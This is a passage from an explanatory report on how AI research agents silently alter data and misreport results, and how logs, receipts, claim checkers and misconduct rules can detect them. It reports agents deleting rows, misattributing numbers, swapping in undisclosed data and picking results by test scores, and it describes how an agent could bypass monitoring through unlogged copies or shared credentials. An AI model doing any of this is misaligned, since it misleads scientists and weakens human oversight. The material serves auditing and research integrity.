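The agent and the harness never hold the server's key, so they cannot forge a receipt or withdraw one after publication. If the harness left the replacement out of its log, the receipt would still be there. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time per receipt, excluding the time to send it to the log.

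A receipt's reliability depends more on who signs it than on its form. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tool calls signs a receipt for each one. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for reading a table it never opened. But whoever controls that software also controls the key, and could produce receipts for calls that never happened.

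Sello can also miss changes. If the agent edits a copy of the table on its own disk, no service receives a request, so none issues a receipt. Valid receipts also don't prove that the scientist has all of them. The operator of the public log could return only ten of twenty, and those ten would pass every check. Searching the whole log, or having services publish in several logs, reduces that risk. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

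### Who could be the second writer in a laboratory

Zhao recommends that guidance ask organisations to name a second writer for each kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. Laboratories already have several systems that could serve as the second writer without Sello, though each covers only part of the data's history.

| Second writer | What it could record in the example | What it would miss |
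|---|---|---|
| The instrument | A signed file with all 1,000 readings, including the five of −40 | Everything after the export |
| The storage server | The change to readings.csv at 10:42, the account that made it, and the earlier version | Edits to copies elsewhere |
| The data repository | The version that the laboratory deposited, with its date and checksum | Everything before the deposit |
| The model's provider | The instructions and tool calls that passed between harness and model | What a script did when it ran |

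The instrument's own file is the best record of the raw data because the instrument writes it before the agent is involved. Comparing this file with the table would reveal the missing rows however the agent had removed them, but not when or by which command. The storage server can supply the time of the change and the account that made it, provided that the agent has its own account. A repository is useful as a separate record only if the laboratory deposits the readings before the agent starts.

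The model's provider is a less obvious source of records to check the log against. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. In the example, the provider's copy might show that the model wrote a line to drop negative values, but the provider doesn't receive the file that the script changed.

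For most laboratories, the storage server is probably the easiest place to start, since many servers can already log access and keep earlier versions. After each session, a simple program can compare the files the server recorded as changed with those the harness logged as changed, and a person can look into any difference.

Two records are independent only if different people control them. If the same administrator or password can alter both the harness's log and the server's, that administrator, or an agent with that password, can erase the record of the deletion from both. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design within a single organisation's control can rule out such collusion. Involving an outside party can at best make the collusion show up as a contradiction between records. Storing a checkpoint of the server's log with another department or a time-stamping authority would at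 least make changes to old entries detectable.

Even without collusion, the comparison fails if the agent can handle the data through an unmonitored path. The agent could copy the table to a laptop, delete the rows there, compute the mean and upload only the report. The server would record one read and one new file, as it would for honest work. Dai and colleagues closed off such paths by running each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A laboratory could do something similar by letting the agent work only in a container where the monitor covers every folder.

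Even when every path is covered, the server and the harness record actions and files but do not check the arithmetic. If the agent computes 19.7 but types 20.0 into the report, both will record the report with 20.0, and their records will match.

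## Tracing reported numbers back to the run that produced them

Someone has to compare the report's text with the stored results to notice that a mean of 19.7 became 20.0. This can be difficult because the wrong number is often a real result from a different calculation. Suppose the agent deletes the five rows, computes the mean, and saves it in results.json with the row count, 995. It then writes in the report, "The mean of the 1,000 measurements is 20.0." The logs and results file are accurate, and the 20.0 comes from a real run, but the sentence is false because the mean of the 1,000 measurements is 19.7.

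### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often they could trace the numbers in papers that agents wrote for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. Most of these papers misdescribed the work behind them. The benchmark's release includes the agents' working files, so the researchers could compare 256 numbers from 18 submissions with the agents' result files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Another 158 were traceable, meaning that a file gave the value for the quantity the sentence described.

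The remaining 53 numbers had no proper support. Six were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. After the researchers corrected for how they had drawn the sample, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. The table gives an example of each pattern.

| Pattern | What the paper reported | Where the value came from |
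|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline it was meant to beat |
| Wrong aggregation | An average error over three random seeds | A single seed, or a different type of error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | A different arm of the experiment |
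| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timing line that read 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

The 20.0 in the example fits the "wrong condition" row because it describes 995 readings, while the sentence is about 1,000. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and an agent may have computed others without saving them, so the missing numbers were not necessarily invented either.

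Two members of the research team labelled the numbers, and they agreed on 45 of the 48 that both labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the count of 47 may be slightly low. All the papers come from one benchmark, and the split between misattributed and missing numbers could differ elsewhere.

### Matching the context and testing decoys

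The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported number. In the labelled papers, this search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many values that nearly any number turns up somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number with the words around the stored value. It uses no language model and works in five steps:

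1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the surrounding text or table labels. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years.
2. It collects numbers from machine-written result files, along with their file paths and labels. It excludes the agent's own prose and code, and ignores bulk data such as tables with more than 200 rows.
3. It finds the stored values that round to the reported number and scores how well each one's labels fit the text.
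4. It repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

The score compares C, the set of content words around the reported number, with E, the set of words that label the stored value:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose the content words in the example's sentence are "mean" and "measurements", and the labels in the results file are "results", "measurements" and "mean". The label set has three words, the sentence set has two, and they share two, so the score is 2 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.82. If a settings file also contained 20.0 as the upper limit of a chart axis, that entry would share no words with the sentence and score 0.

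The decoys for 20.0 are 19.0, 19.2, 19.4, 19.6, 19.8, 20.2, 20.4, 20.6, 20.8 and 21.0. Many individual readings have these values, which is why the checker ignores bulk data. It then computes

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as well) / 11

and requires p to be at most 0.1. If no decoy matches a suitable entry, p is 1/11, or 0.09, and the checker certifies the 20.0. A single decoy that did as well would raise p to 0.18 and block certification.

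Certifying the sentence would be a mistake here because it claims 1,000 measurements, and the checker doesn't check that number because it is a whole number. The checker correctly confirms only that the agent computed a mean of 20.0 for something called "measurements".

### How the checker compares with a language model

Mistakes of this kind were uncommon in the labelled sample. The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. It did about as well on papers the researchers had set aside, where 27 of the 29 numbers it certified were traceable. The researchers also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence the annotators had seen. The table compares the methods on all 211 labelled claims.

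| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the bare value | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Language model | 95% | 36% |

The model found nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were real values from the wrong place. The two methods work well together. On claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable.

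The two parts of the checker prevent different errors. Comparing the context was the main protection against misattribution, raising the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not increase that share, but they protect against numbers that an agent made up. When the researchers gave the checker deliberately wrong values, it certified 18.9% of them without the decoy test and 1.3% with it.

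### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

This caution limits how many claims the checker can certify. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that it certifies only about 23% of all claims, after correcting for the extra certifiable numbers in their labelled sample. In the papers they had set aside, an estimated 57% of the numbers it did not certify were traceable. At these rates, the checker would certify about 23 numbers in a paper with 100, and anyone who treated the other 77 as false would be wrong about roughly 44 of them.

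The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, the checker found the right entry but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words weakened the match. For 18, an unrelated entry such as a log line scored higher. The other 6 failed because neighbouring results had similar labels. Suppose the results file lists daily means of 19.8, 20.0 and 20.2 under labels that differ only in the date, and the report gives 20.0 without the date. Two decoys then match as well as the true value, so the checker does not certify the number, even though it is correct.

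An uncertified number is therefore a reason for a person to look further. The language model can help them decide where to start, since 80% of the uncertified numbers it labeled traceable were traceable.

Low coverage matters less when comparing agents, because the checker seems to miss about the same share of traceable numbers whichever agent wrote the paper. Across 99 submissions, it certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. This partly answers the concern that GPT-6-Astra, which also judged the benchmark, had favoured its own papers, although the comparison included only four of those papers. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 30 of the same submissions and ranked the groups of agents in the same order, but it passed 12 of them, compared with GPT-6-Astra's 6.

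GPT-6-Astra, the judge, gave papers written by Claude-Opus-5.5 high marks for integrity, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge may have checked only a few headline figures, because it had just two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers. They have not labelled enough of Claude-Opus-5.5's numbers to test this hypothesis.

### Four hidden faults in AI scientist systems

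A number can also trace to the right run and still mislead, if the agent chose the run or the data in a way that is not mentioned in the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. They invented a puzzle that required a program to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so neither system could have seen the task in training, and then tested for four faults.

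| Fault | Test | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Pick 4 of 20 datasets, given scrambled names and the best earlier scores | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest level, against 18% when it could not see the earlier scores |
| Leaking test data into training | Wrong labels on 20% or 30% of the test data, so that honest accuracy should not exceed about 80% or 70% | Neither trained on the test data, but both sometimes used other data than they had been given |
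| Choosing a flattering metric | Two equally valid metrics, one of which the noise lowers more | Neither favoured the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric came first in the prompt, and The AI Scientist v2 often used neither |
| Choosing results by their test scores | Five candidate studies, with the test scores reversed in half the trials | Both shifted towards candidates with high test scores |

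The leakage test exposed silent changes that the researchers had not set out to find. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs where the wrong labels should have made that impossible. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of those runs, it logged faster training as its reason, so a reader could have found the substitution in the logs but not in the paper.

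### A choice that leaves every file unchanged

The fourth fault, post-hoc selection, needs no substitution. Choosing among many results by their test scores favours those that did well by luck. Luo and colleagues took sets of five studies that each system had produced and ranked them by their training and validation scores. In half the trials they reversed the test scores, so that the top-ranked study had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same studies either way.

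With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked study in 82% of trials and never chose the bottom-ranked one. With the test scores reversed, it chose the top-ranked study in 31.5% of trials and the bottom-ranked one in 49%. Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the top-ranked study fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The experiment isolated the selection step, so it did not measure how much this selection inflated the results in finished papers.

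Such a choice is hard to detect. Suppose 20 sensors took the readings in the table, and the agent tests each sensor for drift at the usual 5% level. If none of them has drifted and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one sensor gives a significant result and the agent reports only that one, the table still matches its checksum, a rerun gives the same p-value, and the p-value traces to the right result. The only evidence of the selection is the other 19 results, if the agent saved them.

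Newer agents also select results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single test chosen in advance. The prompt invited a search, so these rates are weak evidence about agents that receive a fixed analysis plan. But an agent's own restraint was not a reliable safeguard. In a reanalysis of real data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

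Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this bias by resetting the agent and running it again on many subsamples of the data. They calculate how often the agent chooses the same analysis when it looks favourable, and divide that by how often it chooses the analysis overall. The ratio, λ, shows how much to correct the p-value. By Bayes' rule, for an analysis q with no real effect,

Pr(p ≤ t | agent chose q) = t × Pr(agent chose q | p ≤ t) / Pr(agent chose q) = λt.

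A reported p-value of 0.03 with a λ of 2 therefore becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. In simulations, the correction brought false findings down to about 5%. It requires many extra agent runs, and it assumes that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran, which is not the case if the agent claims to use 1,000 rows but uses 995.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) found selective reporting in a less artificial setting, where agents tried to invent a better way to train models. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe it, the agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned doing so only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

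### What an auditor finds with the logs and code

Luo and colleagues also ran the auditing experiment that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite, and report somewhat lower figures than Kuznetsov and colleagues do. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and planted the rarer faults by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

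Accuracy improved most for data leakage, rising from 46% to 80%, because the code shows which data the system trained on. For post-hoc selection, the model caught 67% of the faulty projects, up from 32%. Even with everything available, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so most of its flags would be false if faults were rare. Newer models would probably do better, but they could not find the 19 unreported sensor tests either if the log left them out. Readers of altered logs usually missed this kind of omission.

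Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out. The results support this particularly for post-hoc selection, which leaves almost no trace in the paper itself.

### Queries and code that do something else

If the agent's code contains the error, a program can sometimes find it without judging the whole project. Dutta and Moharir propose that an agent that queries a database first write an "execution contract", a structured list of the tables, filters and calculations it intends to use. For the readings, the contract might specify the mean of all rows, with no filter. If the agent then runs

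```
SELECT AVG(value) FROM readings WHERE value >= 0
```

a program can report that the query contains a filter missing from the contract. It can find the opposite error as well, a promised filter that the query leaves out. It cannot detect rows that the agent deleted from the table beforehand, because the query then needs no filter. The contract would also have to state the expected number of rows, 1,000, and the program would have to count them.

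A written description cannot replace this check. When Dutta and Moharir had the model summarise its planned operations in ordinary prose, 83 of 100 queries ran, but the answer was consistent with both the query and the summary in only 67 cases. Contracts mainly make mismatches easier to find, and the study does not show that they prevent errors. Correct answers came from faulty queries somewhat less often with contracts than without, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

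A substitution inside a larger program is harder to find because the program may still pass its tests. For example, an agent could replace the mean with the median. The median of all 1,000 readings is also about 20.0, and a test that checks only whether the report contains a number would pass.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SilentSwap, a test built from changes of this kind. It makes five changes to each of 100 software projects, so that the code no longer does what its documentation describes. For example, a program that should count exact matches accepts similar answers instead. The existing tests still pass after every change. To confirm that the behaviour differs, the researchers wrote an additional test for each change, which passes on the original code and fails on the altered code.

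Eight language models then compared the documentation with the code. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.17 and 0.51 for finding the altered code. A program that grouped related pieces of code into a graph and showed the models the relevant parts raised the scores to between 0.23 and 0.61. Every model improved, but even the best one missed much of what had changed. Two other language models did the scoring, so the exact figures are less certain than the general result.

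SilentSwap measures how well monitors find substitutions, not how often agents make them, and its tasks come from software engineering. Sun and colleagues also added their program to a coding agent on five research tasks adapted from known problems. In one, the agent's fallback code had changed how it set random seeds. The agent disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the program and in none without it. Because the problems were already known, this result shows that such a review can work but not how often it would.

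### Linking each claim to its evidence

These methods try to recover a link between a number and its source that the agent could have saved when it wrote the sentence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each claim as a separate record that points to the evidence and, where possible, to the exact value the agent used. A program or a person then adds a verdict such as "supported" or "contradicted". If the agent later corrects the claim, the old version and its verdict stay in the log. The records can be exported to PROV or RO-Crate, so a laboratory could keep them with the rest of the data's history.

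For the sentence about the mean, the records could look like this:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data | readings.csv, 995 rows, hash b71c |
| Result | Mean 20.0, 995 rows, computed from b71c |
| Claim | Mean 20.0, 1,000 rows, with a link to the result |
| Check of the mean | 20.0 and 20.0: supported |
| Check of the rows | 1,000 and 995: contradicted |

The second check exposes the error only because the claim has a separate field for the number of rows. If the record contained the mean alone, the claim would pass, as it passed Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which details a claim must include. For an average, these would be at least the data version, the number of rows and any exclusions.

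In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose a graph that joins sources, reasoning steps and claims with links such as "supports" and "contradicts". They suggest four measures of how easy a report is to audit: the share of claims with a complete path to a source, the share of cited sources that support the claim, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses, and the time a person needs to check a claim. The example would score well on the first measure because the sentence has a source, but badly on the second because the source covers only 995 rows. If an earlier run had saved the mean of 19.7, the report would also score badly on the third for omitting that conflict.

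There is still little evidence that these graphs help. Yin and colleagues describe a design they did not test, and Rasheed and colleagues calculated their measures for an illustrative example. *SciForge* (2026), which describes a working research program, includes a graph of 32 items and 21 links from one session. The graph made it easy to find a fabricated reference to a protein database without searching a long transcript. The developers chose that session as an illustration, so it does not show how often the graph would miss an error.

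The quality of a link between a claim and its evidence depends on who creates it. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a system in which language models identify the claims in a manuscript and flag unsupported ones. A person has to confirm the results, and the developers have not yet measured the models' accuracy. A model that confuses two runs while writing could make the same mistake when it links the claim to its evidence. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) pairs each claim with a check that a computer can run and keeps the original wording beside it, so that a reviewer can judge whether the check tests the claim.

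Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of inserting numbers into the report directly from the results file instead of having the agent retype them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found. For the readings, the report's template would have to take both the mean and the row count from the file. The sentence would then read, "The mean of the 995 measurements is 20.0," and a scientist who knows that the instrument took 1,000 readings could see that five are missing.

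## What silent changes do to reproducibility and to responsibility for research

A wrong number usually spreads beyond the report where it first appeared. Other people, working from files that look complete, copy the table, combine its mean with other results and cite the paper.

### How one deletion spreads

Suppose the scientist publishes the mean of 20.0 and shares the 995-row table. A second group combines the result with two other studies, each with a mean of 19.0 and a standard error of 0.1. A combination of this kind, called a meta-analysis, usually weights each study by 1/SE², so precise results count for more. The standard error is about 0.032 for the 995 rows and 0.137 for all 1,000, which gives weights of about 995 and 53. The other two studies have a weight of 100 each. The combined mean is therefore

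(995 × 20.0 + 200 × 19.0) / 1,195 = 19.83 with the deletion, and

(53 × 19.7 + 200 × 19.0) / 253 = 19.15 without it.

The deletion changed the original mean by only 0.3, but it changes the combined mean by nearly 0.7. The table's greater weight is justified if the five readings were faults, but if the sample really was at −40, the second group has more than doubled an error it cannot detect.

The evidence also gets thinner at each stage.

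| Where the change is now | What a reader has | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The working table | 995 numbered rows | Gaps in the reading numbers, or the instrument's own file |
| The published report | A mean and perhaps a row count | Knowing that the instrument took 1,000 readings |
| The second group's copy | A table that matches its checksum | Asking for the raw data |
| The meta-analysis | One mean and one standard error | Tracing both back to the table |
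| Papers that cite the meta-analysis | The figure 19.83 | Repeating all of the checks above |

Each copy can pass an integrity check if its checksum was computed after the deletion. Corrections do not spread automatically, so if the scientist restores the five rows, the meta-analysis will still give 19.83 until somebody tells the second group.

### Gene names that turned into dates

Spreadsheets are a precedent for tools that alter scientific data without notifying the user. When a biologist opens a list of genes in Excel, it can convert the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 to the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar. It also reads some identifiers as numbers and rounds them, so 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+13. Researchers described the problem in 2004, and two later surveys measured how often it reached published papers.

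| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published in | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 |
| Source | 18 journals | Open-access genomics papers in PubMed Central |
| Papers with gene lists in Excel files | 3,597 | 11,117 |
| Papers with converted names | 704 (19.6%) | 3,436 (30.9%) |

In the first survey, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta used scripts to find columns of gene names and search them for dates and rounded numbers. They then opened every suspect file by hand. They found 23,861 converted names in 987 files, about 24 per file. In 166 of those files, no other column identified the genes, so a reader could not recover the original names.

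Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found in *Gene name errors* that the share of affected papers stayed between 28% and 33% every year, although they had expected publicity from the first survey to reduce it. Their script also looked for five-digit numbers, because spreadsheets store dates as a count of days, and a cell converted to 1 March 2016 becomes 42430 if someone reformats it as a number. Such numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected files they examined. By a rough calculation, that explains less than half of the rise from 19.6% to 30.9% between the two surveys, and the different sample of papers probably explains much of the rest.

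The committee that names human genes eventually renamed those most vulnerable to being converted to dates, so SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 is MARCHF1. The spreadsheet program LibreOffice also stopped converting gene names. Neither change repaired existing files or removed the old names from use. The developers of *Gene Updater*, a web tool that restores converted names, checked files from papers published in June 2022, after the renaming, and found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene names. The tool repaired most of the 28, but not files in which "Mar-01" could have been either MARCH1 or MARC1 and no other column showed which.

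These percentages count papers with at least one converted gene name, and some scientists argue that the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. The percentages can't be used to predict how often agents will alter data, but they show how long a silent change can last even when it is easy to recognise. A script can find a date in a column of genes years later because the date is plainly wrong. After the agent deletes five rows, nothing in the table looks out of place, so nobody could run a similar survey for missing readings.

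### Reproducibility before and after agents

Most published analyses were already hard to rerun before agents arrived. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) tested notebooks, which are files that combine code with its output and explanatory text. They could install the declared software for 10,388 notebooks, of which 1,203 (12%) ran to completion and 879 (8%) reproduced the original result. Brueckner and colleagues note that missing or unusable software libraries were the largest cause of failure. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites an earlier study of notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that 24% ran and 4% gave the same results.

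A missing library does not mean that the data are wrong, but it can prevent a rerun, which is one of the few ways to expose an edit that left no record. Nearly nine in ten of these notebooks could not be rerun, and of the 1,203 that ran, 324 (27%) gave a different result. If an agent's deletion caused a mismatch, a colleague who reran the analysis could easily blame the usual trouble with old code.

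Agents may make this worse because they make analyses so easy to produce. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and asked one to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no link. Both agents had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second found essentially no relationship (p = 0.855).

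These findings conflict less than the p-values suggest. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. Since the researchers told the agents what to find, the experiment cannot show how often agents slant an analysis unprompted. Still, people who read only one report would get the opposite impression from people who read only the other, even if every number in both were correct. The difference comes from dozens of small choices, which a reader can examine only if the agent recorded them.

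There is also a good case that agents could make research easier to check. A person who deletes five cells in a spreadsheet usually leaves no trace, whereas an agent's deletion normally passes through a harness that can log it. Abeysooriya and colleagues recommend scripts over spreadsheets because other people can audit a script step by step, and agents routinely write scripts. Fa and Culjak point out that agents make checking results as easy as producing them. They want researchers to publish each claim with attempts to refute it, and journals to ask for a runnable package that a reviewer's agent can try to break.

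Whether agents deliver this seems to depend heavily on the harness. In Brueckner and colleagues' comparison of their own system with two commercial platforms, only their system's files recorded the software used, even though one of the other platforms ran the same model. The developers scored the comparison themselves, but whether the files list the software is a factual question. Without that kind of support, agents often document their work badly, as nearly all the submissions in *Into the Unknown* showed.

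### When a silent change counts as falsification

Abeysooriya and colleagues blame gene-name errors on software developers, reviewers, editors and researchers, but a finding of research misconduct has to name an individual. In the United States, the main rule for biomedical research is Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR Part 93), which covers work funded by the Public Health Service, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and the new version governs allegations that institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026. In August 2026, the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) listed the same requirements as in force.

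The rule defines falsification as manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, or "changing or omitting data or results", so that the research record does not represent the research accurately. Honest error and differences of opinion are excluded. A finding also requires three things:

1. The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community.
2. The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
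3. The evidence makes misconduct more likely than not.

Deleting the five readings omits data, but whether it misrepresents the research depends on what the scientist then publishes. If the paper reports the exclusion and the reason for it, readers have an accurate account, even if they would have kept the readings. Reporting 20.0 as the mean of 1,000 measurements would be false. The case is harder if the readings really were faulty and the paper doesn't mention them. The mean is then sound but the account of it is incomplete, and a committee might not consider that a significant departure.

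In a misconduct case, the scientist's state of mind matters and the agent's intentions do not, because only an individual person can be accused. A scientist acts knowingly if they are aware of the act, and recklessly if they proceed "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The table gives an interpretation of how these definitions apply to the example, as no published ruling covers such a case.

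| What the scientist did | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to remove the readings and hide the fact | Intentional |
| Saw the deletion in the log and still published "1,000 measurements" | Knowing |
| Had caught the agent dropping rows before, and published without checking | Reckless |
| Had no reason to expect the agent to alter data, and read only its summary | Careless, so probably no finding |
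| Compared the tables but overlooked the missing rows | Honest error |

A scientist who never checked the agent's changes is therefore not automatically reckless. Recklessness requires knowing about the risk, and someone who asked for a small repair to a script may not have known that agents delete data to make scripts run. That excuse weakens as such cases become widely known, and it would hardly work for a scientist who uses agents every day and has read about the failures.

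The line between "careless" and "reckless" supervision remains unclear. While HHS was drafting the rule, several commenters asked for examples to help institutions tell the two apart, but HHS tightened the definition without including any. Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard, in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, cite a 2018 decision in which a judge held that a responsible investigator or author may be liable for recklessly permitting false material. That case concerned a laboratory staffed by humans and fell under the previous rule. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output, which is a stricter view than the one in the table. They accept that charging a scientist with an agent's misconduct would be unprecedented and would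 need clearer guidance on where negligence ends.

*Guidance Documents*, from the HHS Office of Research Integrity (ORI), lists a document on state of mind from May 2026 and another on generative AI from August 2026. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a summary by the consultancy Ankura, reports that the AI guidance leaves the legal standard unchanged. It also reports that the guidance warns that undisclosed or inaccurately described data processing by AI may raise concerns about falsification. Disclosure can help a scientist's defence but does not rule out a finding of misconduct.

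ORI does not require institutions to write AI policies, but it expects such policies to help committees judge a case. If a university told its staff to compare their data before and after every agent session, a scientist who skipped the comparison would find it harder to claim that skipping it was normal practice. The National Science Foundation's policy, quoted in Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, explicitly covers misconduct committed through AI tools, so blaming the agent is not in itself a defence.

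### How an audit trail affects the case

The institution has to prove misconduct, and missing records don't automatically count against the scientist. Destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the scientist did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegation, and so is refusing to hand over records that the scientist claims to have. Never having kept an audit trail is neither of these. However, HHS notes that institutions may also draw adverse conclusions from other facts, so a scientist who had switched off the harness's log could still have to explain why.

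An audit trail mostly helps a scientist who has an honest explanation. The committee must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error. A log containing the request to repair the report, the deletion, and a summary that omits the deletion would support the scientist's claim that they didn't know about it. Without the log, the scientist has a table with 995 rows and an unsupported account of what the software did.

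The same log can also be evidence against the scientist. If it shows that the scientist opened the entry about the deletion before submitting the paper, then they knowingly left the deletion out. If they never opened the log, it proves only that they could have found out. This gives scientists a reason not to look, although avoiding the log for fear of what is in it comes close to the definition of recklessness.

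Laboratories may need these records for years. The rule normally covers the previous six years, but that limit does not apply to a scientist who has since reused or cited the questionable data for possible personal benefit. Every grant application that relies on the 20.0 could extend the period. Ankura adds that ORI's guidance does not specify which AI materials to keep, and that the evidence may be scattered across chat histories, browser sessions and outside platforms.

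Few cases will get that far. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) compares that total with an average of about ten. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, warns that generative AI may increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and argues for standards that apply before anything goes wrong. A rule that depends on the scientist's state of mind cannot address an incorrect mean that nobody knew about.

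### What authors owe for an agent's work

Authors have duties even when they are not at fault. Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists who use agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents did, and answer for the results after publication, because an agent can cause things to happen but cannot bear moral responsibility for them. They compare the agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop, for which the parent who should have been watching is responsible.

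A scientist who cannot review every command an agent runs can still reasonably be expected to compare the table before and after the session. The comparison takes seconds and finds the five missing rows whichever command removed them. If an agent runs 500 commands in an afternoon and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours, and the scientist might as well have done the work. Resnik and colleagues respond to the concern about time by arguing that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour, and that close oversight is warranted while agents are new and known to delete files and ignore instructions. This explains why oversight matters but does not give scientists time to review every command.

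A second objection is that universities do not usually hold a professor fully responsible for a student's misconduct. Resnik and colleagues respond that the student can be held responsible, whereas with an agent there would be nobody else to hold responsible. This is a strong argument for making the scientist correct the record, share the data and reply to critics, but a weaker one for blaming the scientist, since a careful scientist is not culpable just because nobody else is.

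Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, doubts that science requires authors to answer for a whole paper. One alternative he discusses is for each author to be responsible only for their own contribution. That could work for a large team of people, but if an agent cleaned the data, there might be no author responsible for the cleaning. *AI and authorship*, a set of norms from September 2026, avoids this problem by making human authors solely accountable for everything, including checking the data and code.

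The same norms require authors to disclose the name, version and task of any AI tool, including agents that analyse data. The scientist could comply fully by writing that an agent "assisted with data processing", but readers would still not know that it had deleted five readings. Disclosing such changes is much harder than disclosing the tool's use, because it would take a record of the agent's individual decisions.

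### A dataset that changed after publication

Researchers can't easily answer for a paper if nobody can establish what its data were. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, described such a case in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. The case did not involve AI, and Davis gives only his side of it. He had questioned a paper in *JASIST*, an information science journal, which claimed that posting a manuscript on the preprint server bioRxiv increases its citations. The paper's dataset had a column of zeros where other numbers should have been.

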